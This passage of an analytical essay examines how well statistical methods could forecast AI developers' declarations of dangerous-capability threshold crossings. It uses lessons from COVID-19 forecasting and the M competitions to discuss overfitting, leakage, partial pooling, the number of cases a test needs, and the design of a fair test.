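Forecasts of COVID-19 cases were less successful. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) report that only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did for the whole country. Their abstract, however, describes most case forecasts as better than the baseline. Forecasts did worst when cases were changing quickly. During the growth phases of three waves, ranges that should have contained the result 95% of the time contained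 it less than half the time. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021.

The results for the two targets probably differ because deaths come some weeks after positive tests, so a rise in cases gives warning of a rise in deaths. Nearly all the death models used case data, while forecasters of cases had no equally good early signal. Benchmark scores could give early warning of threshold determinations, but mainly to developers, who see the relevant scores before outsiders do.

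Business forecasters took longer to beat simple rules. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reviews 40 years of tests, including the forecasting contests known as the M competitions. In a 1979 study, a naive method was 1.4% more accurate than Box-Jenkins, then the most popular statistical approach. In the third M competition, published in 2000, a method called Theta was 2.46% more accurate than the naive one. The fourth used 100,000 time series. Its winner, which combined a statistical method with machine learning, beat the naive method by 19.3% and an average of simple smoothing methods by 9.4%.

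The organisers' first paper on those results, also called *The M4 Competition*, reports that six entries used only machine learning. All six were less accurate than the average of simple methods, and five were less accurate than the naive method. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, explains that methods trained on each series separately did badly, while the two best entries learned from many series at once.

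The successful forecasters had thousands of outcomes, measured in the same way and known within days or weeks, so they could find and correct their mistakes. Threshold forecasters have nine combinations of developer and risk domain, five crossings, and definitions that differ between companies and change over time. Their task is more like forecasting yearly tourism, where the same review reports that naive forecasts performed very well. Adding outside variables did not help in the tourism competition.

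Threshold forecasters could still gain from one well-chosen piece of information. Cantrell and colleagues describe a study of births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better predictions than a large government register, mainly because it recorded whether people intended to have children. A developer's own expectations might be similarly useful. OpenAI warned in February 2025 that its models were close to helping novices make biological weapons, and that warning was probably more useful than any regression on public test scores.

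### Overfitting, separation and leakage

Richer models can fit a short record very well without learning anything. If a linear regression uses k useless predictors on n cases, its average apparent improvement over the overall rate is

k ÷ (n − 1).

With the 22 rated releases and five predictors unrelated to thresholds, this comes to 5/21, or 24%. If the predictors are normally distributed, the same regression would do about a third worse on new releases than the overall rate would. An analyst who reported only the fit to past data would make a method that worsens forecasts look useful.

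Trying many methods and keeping the best adds to the problem, because the best method's score on past data is partly luck. Cantrell and colleagues guarded against this by using separate data to train the models, choose the best one, and score it. The one-variable baseline was among the candidates, yet it beat the chosen method on 31% of outcomes. With so little data, even a careful selection procedure often picked the wrong candidate.

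Much larger datasets don't fully solve this. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) describes a contest in which 5,507 teams forecast Walmart sales across 42,840 series. Only 48.4% beat the naive method, and 7.5% beat the best benchmark. If the organisers had scored each team's best submission instead of the one it selected, these figures would have been 63.7% and 12.2%. The organisers think many teams chose badly because they relied on misleading scores from earlier data. Dividing the threshold record into five parts to choose a method would leave about one crossing in each part, so the result for a single AI model could determine which method won.

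Logistic regression also has the problem described earlier, which statisticians call complete separation. A vertical step anywhere in the gap between crossings and non-crossings fits the past perfectly. On the exploit-writing test, GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI rated below Critical, scored 5.5%, and Astra scored 31.5%. A new model that scored 15% could therefore be given almost a 0% or almost a 100% chance of crossing, and the data could not show which forecast was better.

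More predictors make separation more likely. With 22 releases and ten unrelated numerical predictors, a line can perfectly separate crossings from non-crossings in half of all possible patterns of outcomes, and in more than half of those with few crossings. Statisticians usually deal with this by penalising steep curves. The forecasts then become less extreme, but with so few crossings they depend heavily on how large a penalty the analyst chooses.

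Leakage occurs when a backtest uses information that a forecaster would not have had at the time. It can happen even if the analyst removes every result published after the forecast date. Someone who builds a forecasting model in late 2026 already knows that reasoning models sped up progress and that cyber thresholds followed biological ones, and this knowledge affects which predictors they try. If the forecasting model uses a capability index, test results from 2026 may have changed the index scores of AI models from 2025. If a language model is asked to "forecast" an old determination, its training data may already include the outcome.

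Randomly splitting releases into training and test sets also leaks information. GPT-5.6 Sol might go into one set and GPT-5.6 Luna into the other, even though OpenAI gave them the same ratings in the same system card. A method could then score well by matching models from the same generation, which would not help it forecast the next one.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a modest kind of richer model that is less prone to overfitting. It estimates each developer's rate by combining its own record with the group's, and gives the developer's record more weight as it grows. If a developer has c crossings in n determinations, the group rate is g, and the group's information is worth m cases, the estimate is

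(c + m × g) ÷ (n + m).

Suppose a developer has one crossing in four determinations and the group rate is 12.5%. If the group's information is worth eight cases, the estimate for the developer is (1 + 8 × 0.125) ÷ (4 + 8) = 2/12, or 16.7%. This is lower than the 25% in the developer's own record because one crossing in four is weak evidence that it crosses thresholds twice as often as its peers. A developer with no crossings in four would get 8.3% instead of zero. With ten crossings in 40, the estimate would be 22.9%, because the developer's 40 determinations would outweigh the group's eight cases.

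The choice of eight depends on how much developers differ. In the standard version of this calculation, eight means that developers' true rates vary around 12.5% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If they do, the expected Brier scores for the next release, averaged over many developers with four past determinations each, are as follows.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
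| Developer's own past rate | 0.122 |
| Group rate | 0.109 |
| Partial pooling | 0.105 |
| Developer's true rate, if anyone knew it | 0.097 |

Partial pooling improves on forecasts from the developer's own record by 13%, but on forecasts from the group rate by only 4%. Knowing every developer's true rate would improve on the group rate by 11%, which is the most that better estimates of developers' average rates could achieve. Larger gains would require distinguishing between releases from the same developer.

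Three developers are too few to estimate how much developers differ, so the analyst has to choose the weight. In this example, the estimate is more cautious than 25% whether the group's information gets a weight of two cases (20.8%) or 30 (14.0%).

The choice of which developers to pool matters more. Partial pooling assumes that the analyst has no reason to expect one developer to cross a threshold more often than another before looking at their records. That is doubtful, because developers differ in how cautious they are. Pooling a cautious company with one that waits for proof would make the forecast too low for the first and too high for the second. The analyst can pool cautious companies separately, but would then have even fewer cases in each group.

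### How many determinations a test needs

Even if a richer model really is better than a baseline, a short record may not show it. To compare two forecasts, the analyst calculates the difference between their squared errors on each case and averages these differences. The number of independent cases needed to detect an average improvement δ, when the differences have a standard deviation s, is about

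n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s ÷ δ)².

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Detecting an improvement of 0.05 when the standard deviation is 0.2 requires about 125 cases (7.85 × 16).

An improvement of 0.05 would be large. Forecasting the overall crossing rate of 23% for every release gives a Brier score of about 0.176 on the releases used to calculate that rate, so lowering the score by 0.05 means a skill score of 0.28. The next table uses that baseline and keeps the standard deviation at 0.2.

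| Improvement in Brier score | Skill score | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.57 | About 30 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | About 125 |
| 0.02 | 0.11 | About 785 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | About 3,100 |

The last two rows may overstate the number of cases needed, because the differences between nearly identical forecasts tend to vary less, and halving the standard deviation cuts the number of cases to a quarter. A standard deviation of 0.2 is still reasonable for forecasts that differ substantially. In the opening section's example of ten releases with two crossings, the richer model beat the cohort baseline by 0.045, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.16. Detecting that improvement reliably would take about 100 such releases.

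The record has 22 rated releases. If they were independent, a test would have only a 22% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.05. The improvement would have to be about 0.12, a skill score of 0.68, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Finding no significant improvement would therefore be very weak evidence against richer models. Even these figures are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, and five crossings are too few for that.

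If releases kept appearing at the same rate as these 22, reaching 125 would take more than nine years from April 2025. Including the routine releases missing from the table would shorten that time, but most of them would cross no threshold and so add little information.

Dependence between releases makes the wait longer. If they come in families of three and the differences within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the test needs twice as many releases, or about 250. A useful test therefore needs releases from more developers and more generations of models, not just more versions of the same ones.

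### How to run a fair test

The M6 competition is a good template for a fair test of threshold forecasts. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, asked teams to forecast the relative performance of 100 stocks and funds on 12 dates, four weeks apart. For each asset, teams gave the probability that its return would rank in each fifth of the group. They could use any information, and the outcomes could not leak into the forecasts because they did not exist yet. Of the 163 teams, 38 (23%) beat the competition's simple benchmark.

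To test threshold forecasts, organisers could ask forecasters every quarter how likely each developer is to announce a threshold crossing in each domain within six and 12 months. Forecasters would register their probabilities publicly in advance. The organisers would also fix the rules for resolving each question beforehand, including which version of a threshold counts, whether a precautionary determination is enough, and how to resolve the question if the developer shelves the model or publishes no finding. One crossing can decide several forecasts with overlapping deadlines, so these forecasts aren't independent, and the number of questions would overstate the amount of evidence.

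Forecasters should answer every question, because otherwise they could improve their average by skipping the hard ones. The COVID-19 organisers couldn't require this, so they set minimum participation levels and adjusted scores for the difficulty of each team's forecasts. That works with thousands of outcomes but would be unreliable with only a few.

A backtest on the existing record could run alongside the live test, as long as it holds out whole developers. The analyst would fit the method to every developer except one, forecast that developer's determinations using only earlier data, then repeat this for each of the others. This shows whether the method works for a developer it wasn't fitted to. The test is demanding because holding out OpenAI leaves only seven rated releases and two crossings to fit to. A method could also fail because OpenAI's thresholds differ from other companies',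 even if its predictors are useful.

The baselines should include the modal rule, the overall rate, a cohort rate, a partially pooled rate and a simple trend line, with one of them named in advance as the main comparison. Each forecaster should enter only one set of forecasts, so that nobody can submit 20 versions and report only the best.

A combined forecast would be worth scoring too, though it might not do as well as the one for COVID-19 deaths. In the Fragile Families Challenge, combining entries barely helped, because the teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. People who forecast thresholds read the same system cards and follow the same benchmarks, so they may also make the same mistakes.

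Every skill score should be reported with an interval. The richer model in the opening section had a skill score of 0.28 against the cohort baseline after ten releases. If we treat the releases as independent and the baseline's score as fixed, an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.45 to just above 1, the score for perfect forecasts. Repeatedly resampling the record and recalculating the score would give a better interval. The analyst should resample whole families of models, because treating sister models as separate evidence makes the interval too narrow.

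The organisers could also ask for forecasts of benchmark scores, as Pimpale and colleagues did in their backtest. Every tested release would then provide a result, and the size of each error is more informative than a yes or no. This could reveal a poor forecasting method within a year or two, well before enough thresholds had been crossed to judge its threshold forecasts. The organisers would still need to score the determinations and the decisions that depend on them, because accuracy on one task may not carry over to another. In M6, differences in teams' forecasting ranks explained only about 10% of the variation in their investment ranks.
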